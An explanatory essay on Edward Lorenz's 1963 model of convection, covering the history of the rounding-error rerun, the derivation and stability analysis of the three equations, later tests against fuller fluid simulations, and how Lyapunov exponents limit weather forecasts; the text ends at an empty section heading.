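# Lorenz's 1963 Model, Its Attractor, and the Difference Between Predicting Weather and Predicting Climate

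## Forecasting from equations, and the rounding error that raised the question

The Lorenz model is a set of three differential equations that Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in 1963 as a much simplified description of a fluid heated from below. Almost none of its solutions ever repeat. Two solutions that start nearly together drift apart until they no longer resemble each other, but every solution ends up moving within the same limited range of values. The model became the standard small example of chaos, meaning behaviour that looks random although exact rules govern it. It also gives meteorologists a precise way to distinguish forecasting weather from forecasting climate.

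*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) describes a usage in which weather is the complete state of the atmosphere at a particular instant. Predicting weather means working out how that state will change. Climate, as a working definition, is the statistics of those states over a long time, including their averages, the spread around those averages, and how often extremes occur. Whether it will rain in Riyadh next Tuesday is a question about weather, while the city's average of about ten rainy days a year, an example from James Gleick's popular history *Chaos*, is part of its climate.

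### States, trajectories and a driven pendulum

A system is deterministic when its present state allows only one future. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it completely at one moment. For a simple pendulum, as Lorenz (1993) points out in *The Essence of Chaos*, two numbers are enough: the position of the bob and its speed, counted as positive in one direction and negative in the other. On a graph with these two numbers as axes, every point is a possible state. This graph shows the pendulum's phase space, and the curve that the pendulum's state traces as it swings is a trajectory.

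The same picture works for larger systems, although nobody can draw it. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wrote the general case as

dXᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(X₁, …, X_M),  i = 1, …, M.

Here M numbers describe the state, and each function Fᵢ gives the rate of change of one of them from the current values of all M. If the functions are smooth enough, exactly one trajectory passes through each point of phase space. A system that returns exactly to an earlier state must therefore repeat what it did before, so its motion is periodic. A nonperiodic system never returns exactly to an earlier state, and when it comes close to one, it eventually departs from the path it followed before.

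A pendulum left to itself slows down because friction at the pivot and drag from the air drain its energy. This loss is called dissipation, and it makes the trajectory spiral in to the point of rest. If a motor rocks the pivot back and forth on a fixed schedule, the pendulum can keep moving for as long as the motor runs. The motor is a forcing, an influence from outside the system, and the state now needs a third number for where the motor is in its cycle. In the atmosphere, the sun's heating is the main forcing, while friction and heat loss provide the dissipation. Lorenz wanted both in his equations. Without dissipation, a quantity such as total energy would forever keep whatever starting value the investigator chose, and without forcing, everything would come to a stop.

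In linear equations, each unknown is multiplied only by a constant, never by another unknown. A dissipative linear system settles into a constant response under constant forcing and a periodic response under periodic forcing. For that reason, Lorenz noted, people had sometimes attributed irregular flow to irregular forcing. A motor-driven pendulum making small swings is very nearly linear and settles into a regular motion matching the motor's. When the swings are large, the pull back towards the bottom no longer grows in proportion to the angle, and at some settings of the motor the pendulum keeps moving irregularly even though the motor runs steadily. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) uses this pendulum as one of its examples of chaos.

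The equations for air are nonlinear too, because the wind carries heat, moisture and its own momentum, so unknowns are multiplied together. Laboratory experiments in the 1950s had already shown the consequence in water. Dave Fultz in Chicago and, separately, Raymond Hide rotated a basin of water while steadily heating its rim and cooling its centre. Depending on the settings, the flow was symmetric and steady, formed a regular train of waves, or kept shifting without repeating.

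Forecasting requires more than determinism. Nobody knows a starting state exactly, so a forecaster also has to assume that a nearly right start leads to a nearly right result. Physicists had long made that assumption without stating it, and it had worked well. Gleick observes that a small error in fixing the position of Halley's Comet in 1910 caused only a small error in predicting its return in 1986.

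### Two ways to make a forecast

The effort to calculate the weather dates from 1904, when the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes set out in principle how to do it. Newton's second law gives the rate at which the wind at a point is changing if the forces there are known, and the laws of thermodynamics give the rate for temperature. Applying these rates over a short interval produces a new state, from which the calculation can be repeated. This was very hard in practice. Lynch (2004) recounts in *Richardson's Forecast* that, also in 1904, Max Margules showed that one obvious method was bound to fail. That method computed pressure changes from the continuity equation, which tracks the air flowing in and out of a region. Felix Exner attempted real calculations a little later, but with a drastically simplified atmosphere.

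According to Lorenz, by the middle of the twentieth century nobody had yet produced an acceptable forecast based mainly on the equations. Forecasters relied on synoptic meteorology, the study of the recurring structures on a weather map, such as highs, lows, jet streams, and hurricanes. They learned how each kind of structure usually moves and develops, drew their best guess at the next day's map, and read the local weather off it.

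Lewis and Lakshmivarahan (2024), in *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961*, date the first successful computer forecasts to 1949, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. From 1955, forecasting centres in the United States and Sweden ran such calculations, which meteorologists call numerical weather prediction, as a routine service, looking up to 72 hours ahead. The method was still crude. The main model treated the atmosphere as a single level, and the more elaborate two-level models that researchers also ran did no better.

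Computers also helped a rival. Statistical forecasters left the physics out and looked for rules in past records, and the type of rule that got most attention was linear:

New York temperature tomorrow = a + b × (Chicago temperature today) + c × (St. Louis humidity yesterday) + …

The method was attractive because mathematicians had long known how to find the constants a, b and c that best fit a set of records, and a machine could now do this for many predictors at once. It also needed no theory of storms. Some supporters read a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener as proof that no other method, including numerical weather prediction, could beat a linear one. Many dynamic meteorologists, who worked from the physical equations, thought the approach pedestrian because a good fit did not explain why the atmosphere behaved as it did.

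Lorenz belonged to the dynamic camp, but in 1955 he took over Thomas Malone's post at MIT and, with it, a statistical forecasting project. After studying the formulas for a year, he concluded that they mostly did numerically what synoptic forecasters did by eye, which was to move each high or low at a speed between its recent speed and its normal one. He also thought that Wiener's statements were correct but that the forecasters were misreading them. Not everyone in the statistical community accepted these views, and Lorenz later wrote that they may have regarded him as an infiltrator.

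At a meeting in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1956, Lorenz proposed a test. He would choose a set of nonlinear equations, have a computer generate a long solution, and treat the output as if it were a weather record. Then he would fit the best possible linear rules to it. Unlike a real weather record, this one could be forecast perfectly by running the program a second time. If linear rules matched every other method, they would have to forecast it perfectly too.

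### An atmosphere that would not repeat

A colleague, Robert White, suggested that Lorenz buy a computer for his office, at a time when hardly anybody had one. They chose a Royal McBee LGP-30, a noisy machine the size of a large desk. It had 4,096 words of memory and could do a multiplication in 17 milliseconds, which made it about a thousand times as fast as a desk calculator.

Lorenz derived his equations by simplifying a type of model already used for weather prediction. His version had two layers of air, with winds tied to the pattern of pressure, and twelve variables for the strengths of a few broad patterns of flow (he began with fourteen and dropped two). He added heating that drew the temperature towards a standard distribution, and friction at the ground and between the layers.

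Lorenz's first runs were useless because the artificial weather settled into a steady state, which a linear rule can easily forecast by predicting that tomorrow will equal today. Later he found a solution that went through a cycle, resembling one of the regimes in Fultz's rotating basin, and he eagerly began fitting the formulas. Then he realized that this solution was no use either, because the rule "each variable will have the value it had one cycle ago" is also linear and never fails for a periodic solution. He needed a nonperiodic atmosphere to properly test the linear method.

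In 1959, Lorenz had to submit a title for a symposium in Tokyo the following year. He sent in "The Statistical Prediction of Solutions of Dynamic Equations", hoping to find the nonperiodic solution he needed in time. He found it when he let the heating vary with longitude as well as latitude, roughly as continents and oceans make it vary on Earth. The best linear rules forecast the model's weather far from perfectly, which refuted the general claim that linear rules can match any other method. The result did not show that numerical weather prediction, with its coarse models and patchy observations, was already the better way to forecast real weather.

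### The rerun

The program advanced the weather in steps of six simulated hours and printed the variables once per simulated day, or about once a minute in real time. To fit them on one line, Lorenz had it round each value to three decimal places. The machine stored more digits; Gleick gives the example of a stored .506127 that was printed as .506.

Lorenz wanted to look at one stretch in more detail, so he stopped the machine, typed in a line from an earlier printout, and restarted it. He went for coffee, and when he came back about an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months of weather and the new numbers were nothing like the old ones.

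Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube, a common fault. Before calling for service, he compared the two printouts to find where the error had begun, which would speed up the repair. A sudden break would have suggested a failed component, but he found none. The new values at first repeated the old ones, then differed by one unit in the last printed place, then by several, and then in the place before that. The differences doubled about every four simulated days until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. This gradual growth suggested that the error came from the numbers he had typed in. They were rounded, and the rounding errors had been growing since the first step.

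The arithmetic supports Lorenz's account. Dropping the last three digits of .506127 leaves an error of about one part in four thousand. An error that size must double about twelve times to become as large as the number itself, which takes about 48 days at four days per doubling.

Lorenz typed in the model's own output, not atmospheric readings, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* reports. Retellings have also blurred which model he was using, which was the 12-variable one. The three famous equations came later, in 1961, when he was looking for a simpler system that would behave the same way.

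The usual date for the rerun is also wrong. Many accounts put it in 1961, and Gleick specifies the winter of that year, but Lorenz had already described it in public in November 1960, after giving a talk in Tokyo on the linear rules. Bert Bolin, a meteorologist from Stockholm, asked whether he had tried changing the initial condition slightly. Lorenz replied that he had, and that with any observational error at the start, "eventually the error predominates". Lewis and Lakshmivarahan place the discovery in 1959. They also report some scepticism in the hall. Jule Charney, a leading figure in numerical weather prediction, asked what would happen in a system with many more degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary). This was a fair question, which Lorenz could not settle with a twelve-variable model.

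Two programmers did much of the work on the LGP-30, and most histories left them out. In 2017 Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at MIT, noticed one of their names in the acknowledgements of the 1963 paper, and Quanta Magazine's *The Hidden Heroines of Chaos* (2019) describes what he found. Margaret Hamilton arrived in the summer of 1959 with a new mathematics degree and no training in programming, which hardly anyone had then. She corrected programs by hand on the paper tape, poking a hole to make a 1 and covering a hole with Scotch tape to make a 0. If the rerun happened between that summer and the Tokyo meeting, she was programming the LGP-30 at the time. She left in 1961 and later led the team that wrote the onboard flight software for Apollo. Ellen Fetter, whom Hamilton hired and trained as her replacement, ran the calculations for the three equations, and Lorenz thanked her in print for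 "handling the many numerical computations". Rothman thinks both women would be co-authors today.

Lorenz quickly saw the consequence for forecasting. Nobody measures the temperature and wind to three decimal places, and forecasters have to interpolate between observing stations. If the real atmosphere behaved like his model, the long-range forecasting his colleagues hoped for would be impossible, however good their equations were.

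The second run did not reproduce the first, but it came from the same equations under the same heating, and Motter and Campbell point out that the trajectories from the rounded numbers were just as representative of the model's behaviour as the originals. Either printout could therefore show what sort of weather this artificial atmosphere produces, and how often, even though the rerun was no use for finding the weather on a given day of the second month. This raised the question of what can be forecast far ahead if the details cannot.

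## The three equations and the fluid layer behind them

Lorenz found his simpler system in the work of Barry Saltzman, who was computing how a fluid moves when its lower surface is warmer than its upper one. Lord Rayleigh had analysed the same problem in 1916.

Rayleigh considered a layer of uniform depth H with a fixed temperature difference ΔT between bottom and top. The fluid can stay at rest. Heat then passes upward by conduction alone, and the temperature falls in a straight line with height. But the warm fluid at the bottom is lighter than the fluid above it, so a parcel that drifts upward tends to keep rising, while friction slows it and conduction cools it to the temperature of its surroundings. The outcome depends on a single quantity, now called the Rayleigh number:

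Ra = gαH³ΔT / (νκ)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, α measures how much the fluid expands when it warms, ν is its viscosity, and κ is the rate at which heat diffuses through it. Above a critical value of Ra, the motionless state becomes unstable and the fluid turns over in parallel rolls, with neighbouring rolls turning in opposite directions. If the fluid slides along both surfaces without friction, which is the easiest case to solve, the critical value is 27π⁴/4, or about 657.5. The rolls that form at this value are about 1.4 times as wide as the layer is deep.

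### From a continuous fluid to three numbers

Rayleigh's result gives the point at which motion begins. To find out what the motion does afterwards, Saltzman needed the equations of the fluid itself. If all the motion lies in one vertical plane, with x horizontal and z upward, a single function ψ describes the flow. It is called the stream function, and in a steady flow the fluid moves along its contour lines. A second function, θ, is the difference between the actual temperature and the straight-line profile of the fluid at rest. In the form that Lorenz took from Saltzman, the equations are

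∂(∇²ψ)/∂t = −J(ψ, ∇²ψ) + ν∇⁴ψ + gα ∂θ/∂x

∂θ/∂t = −J(ψ, θ) + (ΔT/H) ∂ψ/∂x + κ∇²θ

The quantity ∇²ψ is the local spin of the fluid. J(ψ, f) stands for (∂ψ/∂x)(∂f/∂z) − (∂ψ/∂z)(∂f/∂x) and represents the flow carrying a quantity f along. The spin changes because the flow carries it along, friction damps it, and buoyancy turns the fluid wherever temperature varies sideways. The temperature changes because the flow carries θ along, rising fluid brings warmth up from below, and conduction spreads heat.

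Both functions have a value at every point, so the state consists of infinitely many numbers. Saltzman wrote each function as a sum of waves, each a product of sines and cosines with a fixed shape and a changing amplitude. This turned the two equations into infinitely many ordinary differential equations, one per amplitude. He kept a finite number of them, a method Lorenz had proposed in 1960. When Saltzman solved these numerically, all but three amplitudes shrank toward zero in some runs. The other three kept fluctuating irregularly and did not appear to repeat.

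Lorenz noticed that a model with only those three amplitudes from the start would have produced the same solutions. Leaving out constant factors, he set

ψ ∝ X sin(πax/H) sin(πz/H)

θ ∝ √2 Y cos(πax/H) sin(πz/H) − Z sin(2πz/H)

where a fixes the width of the rolls relative to their depth. Multiplying this out shows exactly what the shortcut discards. The term J(ψ, ∇²ψ) is zero for a single wave, so the flow does not distort its own pattern. When the flow acts on the Y wave, the product is sin(2πz/H), which is precisely the Z pattern. When it acts on the Z pattern, two waves of equal size appear. One has the shape of the Y wave. The other, cos(πax/H) sin(3πz/H), has no place in the model, and Lorenz dropped it. For a fluid that starts out in just these three patterns, every difference between the model and the two-dimensional fluid begins with that one missing wave.

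What remains is the Lorenz model:

X′ = −σX + σY

Y′ = −XZ + rX − Y

Z′ = XY − bZ

The prime means the rate of change with respect to a rescaled, dimensionless time. For a layer of water one centimetre deep, one unit of this time lasts roughly three-quarters of a minute.

X measures how strongly the rolls turn, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. When X and Y have the same sign, warm fluid is rising and cold fluid is sinking. Z measures how far the average vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. When Z is positive, the temperature changes fastest near the top and bottom surfaces and is more even in between.

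In the equation for X, buoyancy (σY) drives the rolls and friction (−σX) slows them. In the equation for Y, the circulation creates a temperature contrast by lifting warm fluid and pushing down cold fluid (rX), while conduction reduces it (−Y). The remaining term, −XZ, can be grouped with rX to give (r − Z)X. As convection evens out the temperature in the middle of the layer, Z grows, and the same circulation produces less contrast than before. In the equation for Z, the heat that the rolls carry upward bends the vertical temperature profile (XY), and conduction straightens it again (−bZ). The only nonlinear terms are −XZ and XY, and both come from the flow carrying heat.

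The equations have three parameters. The Prandtl number σ = ν/κ compares how fast momentum and heat diffuse through the fluid. The parameter r is the Rayleigh number divided by its critical value, so it measures the strength of the heating. The third, b = 4/(1 + a²), depends only on a, which describes the shape of the rolls. Lorenz followed Saltzman in taking σ = 10 and a² = 1/2, which makes b = 8/3. Baines (2008), in *Classics in physical geography revisited*, calls σ = 10 realistic for water.

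### Rest, steady rolls and the loss of both

The model has at most three states in which nothing changes, and one can find them by setting all the rates to zero. The equation for X requires Y = X. The equation for Y then becomes X(r − 1 − Z) = 0. If X is zero, so are Y and Z, and the fluid is at rest. If X is not zero, then Z = r − 1, and the equation for Z gives X² = b(r − 1). Real solutions of this kind exist only when r is greater than 1. They come as a pair,

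X = Y = ±√(b(r − 1)), Z = r − 1,

representing rolls that turn steadily in one direction or the other. The model treats the two directions alike, since reversing the signs of X and Y together leaves all three equations unchanged.

A steady state matters in practice only if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Near rest, XZ and XY are products of two tiny numbers, so one can ignore them. Z then decays by itself, while X and Y change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ satisfies

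λ² + (σ + 1)λ + σ(1 − r) = 0.

For r below 1, both solutions are negative and the disturbance dies out. For r above 1, one is positive and the disturbance grows. Convection therefore begins at r = 1, in agreement with Rayleigh.

The same procedure applied to the steady rolls gives a cubic equation:

λ³ + (σ + b + 1)λ² + b(r + σ)λ + 2σb(r − 1) = 0

At the heating rates that matter here, one solution is real and negative and the other two are a complex pair. A complex pair means that the disturbed rolls alternately speed up and slow down. The swings shrink if the real part of the pair is negative and grow if it is positive, and the change from one to the other comes at

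r = σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1).

With σ = 10 and b = 8/3, the steady rolls become unstable when the heating parameter r exceeds 470/19, or about 24.74. If σ were smaller than b + 1, no amount of heating would make them unstable. Just below 24.74, the rolls survive small disturbances, but some other starting states lead to irregular motion that never ends.

Neither rest nor steady convection is stable when r exceeds 24.74. Because this calculation holds only for small disturbances, it can't be used to determine what replaces them, so Lorenz used a computer. He chose r = 28, which is slightly above the value at which the rolls become unstable but 28 times the Rayleigh number at which convection starts. The steady rolls are then at (6√2, 6√2, 27) and (−6√2, −6√2, 27), where 6√2 is about 8.5.

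### The run from (0, 1, 0)

Lorenz started the fluid almost at rest, with X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 0, and advanced it in time steps of 0.01. For each step, the program made two provisional steps forward, using the rates at the start of each, and took the midpoint between where it had begun and where it had ended up. The LGP-30 needed about a second per step, so the first 3,000 steps took some fifty minutes, not counting the printing. His printed values show the opening of the run:

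| Step | X | Y | Z | State of the fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | Almost at rest |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 0.7 | Warm fluid rises, cold fluid sinks, and both speed up |
| 35 | 15.0 | 26.8 | 20.1 | Convection is far stronger than in the steady rolls |
| 45 | 17.4 | 5.5 | 48.3 | The temperature contrast is collapsing |
| 50 | 9.7 | −6.7 | 41.5 | Warm fluid is sinking and slows the rolls |
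| 60 | −2.0 | −8.9 | 29.8 | The rolls have reversed |
| 85 | −8.4 | −9.5 | 25.8 | Close to steady convection |

The overshoot happens because the rolls accelerate so quickly that they carry warm fluid over the top and down the other side before it has cooled. Once warm fluid is sinking and cold fluid is rising, buoyancy opposes the motion, which stops and then restarts in the opposite direction.

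By step 85 the system looks as if it is settling down. Between steps 85 and 150 the convection strengthens and weakens once, and the oscillation grows so little that the change is barely visible in the printed figures. According to the cubic equation, small swings at r = 28 last about 62 steps, and each is about 6 percent larger than the one before. They keep growing for about 25 swings, until around step 1650 one is large enough to reverse the direction of rotation.

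After that, the rolls reversed at irregular intervals. Lorenz printed every peak of Z with the sign of X, so we can count how many times the system circled one steady state before crossing to the other. Between steps 1722 and 3625, the counts are 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. The heating stayed constant during this time, and the calculation used no random numbers.

The reversals still followed a pattern. The state crossed to the other side after Z peaked above about 38.5. The higher the peak, the closer the state landed to the steady state on that side, and the more turns it needed to move back out. One peak at 45.0, for example, led to eight turns in a row. Later in the paper, Lorenz reduced this pattern to a rule linking each peak to the next. Baines notes that other starting values, or slightly different parameters, give similar results, so the irregularity does not depend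 on a particular starting point.

### What happens when more waves stay in

Lorenz wrote that the equations might be realistic when the Rayleigh number is slightly above critical, but that their solutions could not be expected to resemble the fluid's when convection is strong, because the truncation was extreme. He also pointed out that the threshold for unstable rolls applies to his three equations and not to the full equations for ψ and θ.

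Later work supports both parts of that warning. Olson and Doering (2022), in *Heat transport in a hierarchy of reduced-order convection models*, write that the model gives the correct Rayleigh number for the onset of convection (r = 1) and represents two-dimensional convection accurately just above that value.

The three equations do not describe the fluid correctly at the heating Lorenz used. In *Systematic comparison between the generalized Lorenz equations and DNS*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2021) solved the two-dimensional fluid equations in detail at r = 30 and ran the three equations from a matching start. The two solutions agreed briefly, but then the three equations became chaotic while the detailed simulation spiralled in to steady convection. Its steady rolls were also stronger than the model's, with X at about 12.5 instead of 8.8. In the detailed simulation, energy passes from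 the large rolls to finer and finer waves, many of which grow too large to ignore. Park and colleagues needed roughly 18 waves in each direction to reproduce the pattern accurately. Their intermediate versions, with four, six or eight waves each way, also settled into steady states, though not always the right one. The detailed simulation remained steady until r reached 50. It then oscillated regularly, and above 58 it moved on tori, combining several independent rhythms.

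Smaller extensions of the model lead to the same conclusion about the threshold. Bo-Wen Shen's five-variable version adds two finer vertical patterns, including the one Lorenz dropped. These patterns take up part of the temperature distortion and conduction damps them, which steadies the flow. Shen (2015) reports in *A six-dimensional Lorenz model* that steady convection in the five-variable version stays stable up to r = 42.9. With seven variables, chaos does not begin until r is about 116.9, according to Shen's *Hierarchical scale dependence associated with the extension of the nonlinear feedback loop* (2016).

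Adding waves does not always make the flow calmer or the model better. Curry (1978), in *A generalized Lorenz system*, kept 14 variables and still found a chaotic attractor that broadly resembles Lorenz's, although the system became chaotic by a different route, through motion on tori. A nine-variable version in *Generalized Lorenz models and their routes to chaos*, with waves chosen to conserve energy when friction and heat loss are absent, becomes chaotic by the same route as the original three-variable model. Some extensions are physically worse than the original. Olson and Doering describe a six-variable model by Louis Howard and Ruby Krishnamurti in which some solutions grow without limit, and *Minimal atmospheric finite-mode models preserving symmetry and generalized Hamiltonian structures* (2009) lists failures to conserve energy or vorticity (spin) among the faults of such extensions.

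Curry, Herring and colleagues (1984) tested the chaos most directly, in *Order and disorder in two- and three-dimensional Bénard convection*, by increasing the number of waves from Lorenz's three towards the full two-dimensional equations. As they added waves, the chaos first increased unevenly and then abruptly declined. With enough waves they found no strong chaos, and they concluded that the two-dimensional chaos was a product of inadequate resolution.

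They then allowed the fluid to move in all three dimensions. At σ = 10, regular oscillation began at about 40 times the critical Rayleigh number, a second frequency appeared at about 50 times, and chaos set in at about 65 times. So a layer heated from below can become chaotic, but this requires more than twice the heating Lorenz used and motion in a direction his equations leave out.

### Why the example still counts

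More recently, Khodabandehlou and Maes (2026) criticised the heating term, rX, in *Local Detailed Balance in the Lorenz Model*. They show that it violates a condition from statistical physics that connects the forces driving a system with the entropy it produces. When they replace the term and adjust the damping to match, the chaos disappears, and in their main example the system repeats a single loop about every 11 time units, with a long quiet phase and a short, violent burst. However, their model drives the flow with a constant push instead of with heating from below, so it describes a different physical situation. The result is evidence that the irregular behaviour depends on the exact form of the equations, but it has little bearing on how Rayleigh's fluid behaves.

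Khodabandehlou and Maes also give the standard reply to the truncation criticism, that Lorenz was probably not trying to model convection accurately. Their "probably" is too cautious, because Lorenz stated in his 1963 paper that he was interested in the system for "the nonperiodic nature of its solutions", not for what it might contribute to the study of convection.

Lorenz needed only one example to show that a system with exact laws, constant forcing and dissipation need not eventually become steady or periodic. The example did not have to resemble a real fluid, but it did have to belong to this class of systems, as the Lorenz model does. The term rX supplies the forcing, and −σX, −Y and −bZ supply the dissipation. The nonlinear terms represent transport by the flow, as in the atmosphere, and they leave the sum X² + Y² + Z² unchanged, so they cannot cause runaway growth by themselves. Lorenz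 showed that every solution stays within bounds. His evidence that the irregularity never ends came from a finite computation, and he acknowledged that it was strong but not a mathematical proof. Others supplied the proof only decades later.

Motter and Campbell call the equations a crude model of a region of the atmosphere that the sun heats from below. Baines says that the system has the right mathematical structure but does not come from a direct analogue of the atmosphere. Baines's reading is safer, because at r = 28 the equations describe even a simple layer of fluid badly. The equations do establish that constant heating and exact laws can produce weather-like irregularity, but observations and much larger models are needed to determine whether the atmosphere works this way.

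## How small errors grow

Lorenz's rerun showed that rounding errors grew in one twelve-variable model, but that might have been peculiar to the model. In the 1963 paper, before introducing the convection equations, he showed that any system that stays within bounds and never repeats itself must be unstable.

### The argument from near-returns

A trajectory that stays forever in a bounded region of phase space must eventually come within any given distance, however small, of a state it passed through earlier, because the region has limited room.

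A trajectory is stable if any other trajectory that passes close enough to it stays close from then on. If a system on a stable trajectory returns close enough to an earlier state, it will therefore stay close indefinitely to the path it took from that state the first time. It will repeat itself at least approximately, which Lorenz called quasi-periodic behaviour. If a system does not repeat itself in this way, its trajectory is unstable, and some of the states closest to it have futures that do not stay close to its own.

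The argument assumes that a finite number of variables describes the state, that trajectories stay within bounds, and that exactly one trajectory passes through each state. It also assumes that states that start close enough together will still be close after any fixed time. This assumption does not contradict the conclusion, because the longer the time, the closer together the states may have to start.

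The result applies in full only to a trajectory without transients, one that keeps returning close to every state it has visited. A system that is still settling down may not do this. In that case, Lorenz could show only that any stability a nonperiodic trajectory has must fade, so that neighbouring trajectories must start closer and closer to it to stay close. He thought such trajectories were possible in theory but unlikely in real fluids. He remarked that if the atmosphere followed one, we ought to master long-range forecasting as soon as possible, because it would get harder the longer we waited.

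Lorenz was careful about applying this to the real atmosphere. People do not usually regard the atmosphere as finite or deterministic, and nobody has watched it forever to check that it never repeats. He therefore restated the argument in terms of analogues, which are two observed states so alike that observational errors could account for the differences. If analogues have occurred, the weather after them must eventually have differed, since nobody has seen the atmosphere become periodic, so no forecasting scheme could have been right both times. This conclusion holds even if the atmosphere is not deterministic. If no analogues have occurred, an accurate long-range scheme might still exist. The argument gives no time scale, and Lorenz wrote that the limit could conceivably be a few days or a few centuries.

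His printout of the convection model happens to contain an analogue. At step 1882 the values of X, Y and Z are 14.6, 7.4 and 41.3, and at step 3625 they are −14.6, −7.4 and 41.3. The second state is the mirror image of the first, with the rolls turning the other way. Because the equations treat both directions alike, an exact mirror image would have an exactly mirrored future. These are the peaks of Z that followed, starting with the peak at each of those steps:

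From step 1882: 41.3, 37.0, 39.3, 40.8, 37.9, 41.5, 36.8, 38.9, 42.3, 35.7, 37.1

From step 3625: 41.3, 37.0, 39.4, 40.7, 38.0, 42.1, 35.9, 37.5, 40.4, 38.5, 45.0

The rolls reverse at the same points in both sequences for eight peaks. The eighth peak is 38.9 in the first sequence, just high enough to reverse the rolls, but 37.5 in the second, where they keep turning the same way. Lorenz's program printed only one decimal place, so the two starting states could have differed by up to 0.1 in each variable. That difference was enough to separate the sequences in about six time units.

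### From one peak to the next

In the run from (0, 1, 0), the height of each peak of Z seemed to determine whether the rolls would reverse and how many turns would follow. Lorenz therefore suspected that he could predict each peak from the one before it, and he plotted every peak against the next.

Within rounding error, the points fell on a single curve. It rises to a sharp point at about 38.5 and then falls. In one stretch of the run, successive peaks of 35.2, 36.5 and 38.3 lie on the rising left side. The next peak, 43.5, lies far down the right side and is followed by a peak of only 34.2.

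Lorenz pointed out that someone who knew nothing about the equations could use this curve to forecast the next peak, then use that peak to forecast the one after it. This is a statistical rule like the linear ones he had tested in Tokyo, except that the curve rises and then falls. The forecasts would still go wrong after a while, because the curve appears to be steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, which makes a small error in one peak grow larger in the next.

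To study this exactly, Lorenz replaced the curve with two straight lines and rescaled the peaks to lie between 0 and 1:

Mₙ₊₁ = 2Mₙ  if Mₙ < ½

Mₙ₊₁ = 2 − 2Mₙ  if Mₙ > ½

At exactly one half there is no next value. That case corresponds to a trajectory that runs straight into the state of rest and stays there. For all other values, the rule is simple enough to follow by hand. Here are two sequences that start 0.001 apart:

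| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.144 |

The gap doubles at every step up to the seventh. The two values then lie on opposite sides of one half, so the next step gives a gap of 0.144 instead of 0.256. The doubling has to stop eventually because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart. While the gap is small, an initial difference ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps.

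The first sequence is periodic from step 2, alternating between 0.8 and 0.4. Every starting value that is a fraction either ends up in a cycle like this or hits one half and stops. All other starting values, which are almost all numbers between 0 and 1, give sequences that never repeat. Small differences from a cycle also double, so a sequence that comes near one moves away again.

The real curve behaves the same way, except that its steepness varies, so the gap grows by a different factor each time. For instance, a peak of about 39.8 should be followed by peaks of the same height forever. Lorenz's run came close to this cycle at step 5340, with successive peaks of 39.7, 39.9, 39.4, 40.5, 38.4 and 44.3. Over these six peaks, the distance from 39.8 grew from 0.1 to 4.5.

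### The Lyapunov exponent and the price of precision

The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth for the full model, in continuous time. If δ(0) is a tiny error at the start and δ(t) is its size at time t, the exponent is the average exponential growth rate over an unlimited time:

λ = lim (1/t) ln[δ(t)/δ(0)]  as t → ∞

Mathematicians treat the error as infinitesimal, which means it stays so small throughout that they can ignore its square and higher powers. A model with three variables has three exponents. The flow deforms a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and the exponents are the long-run average rates at which the ellipsoid's three axes lengthen or shorten.

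For the Lorenz model at the standard parameters, the Lyapunov exponents are about 0.906, 0 and −14.57. The positive exponent is the average rate at which nearby states separate. The zero exponent describes errors along the trajectory, which put the system slightly ahead or behind on the same path by an amount of time that, on average, neither grows nor shrinks. The large negative exponent describes how quickly trajectories that start off the attractor approach it. Lorenz found that any small volume of phase space contracts at a constant rate, and the three exponents must add up to that rate, −(σ + b + 1), or −13.67.

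With an exponent of 0.906, a tiny error grows about 2.5-fold per time unit on average and doubles every ln 2/0.906, or about 0.77, time units. The two-line rule, which doubles an error at each peak of Z, gives nearly the same rate, because the peaks in Lorenz's run come about 0.76 time units apart on average once the reversals have begun.

Other published values of the exponent differ because some sources use base-2 logarithms, which turn 0.906 into about 1.31 bits per time unit, and others use different parameters. *How to test for partially predictable chaos* (Wernecke, Sándor and Gros, 2016) gives exponents of 1.18, 0 and −14.85 for r = 180.70. Slightly stronger heating can make the model less chaotic. At r = 180.95 the largest exponent is only 0.14, and at r = 181.10 it is zero because the model has settled into a periodic loop.

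The exponent also tells us what a better measurement is worth. If the starting error is δ and a forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, it lasts for about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

How long a forecast stays useful depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so cutting that error by a factor of a thousand adds ln(1000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units (roughly ten circuits), however accurate the measurement already was. If an error of 1 makes the forecast useless, a starting error of one thousandth gives 7.6 time units, a millionth gives 15.2, and a billionth gives 22.9. If errors grew in proportion to time instead, a measurement a thousand times better would make the forecast last a thousand times as long.

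According to this formula, a forecaster can predict the Lorenz model's state at any chosen time by starting accurately enough, although the required accuracy soon becomes impractical. The real atmosphere may differ, with a limit on prediction that no increase in accuracy can extend.

The formula also stops applying once the error is large, and what happens then varies with r. Wernecke and colleagues followed 10,000 pairs of trajectories that started a hundred-millionth of a unit apart. At r = 180.70, the pairs spread across the whole range of the model's motion soon after the prediction time T. At r = 180.78, the exponent was still clearly positive (0.47), but the pairs separated only to the width of a narrow band around a loop and stayed that close for a very long time. A forecaster would no longer know the exact state, but would still know roughly where on the loop the system was. A positive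 exponent therefore rules out exact long-range forecasts, but doesn't determine how quickly all useful information disappears.

### Good days and bad days for forecasting

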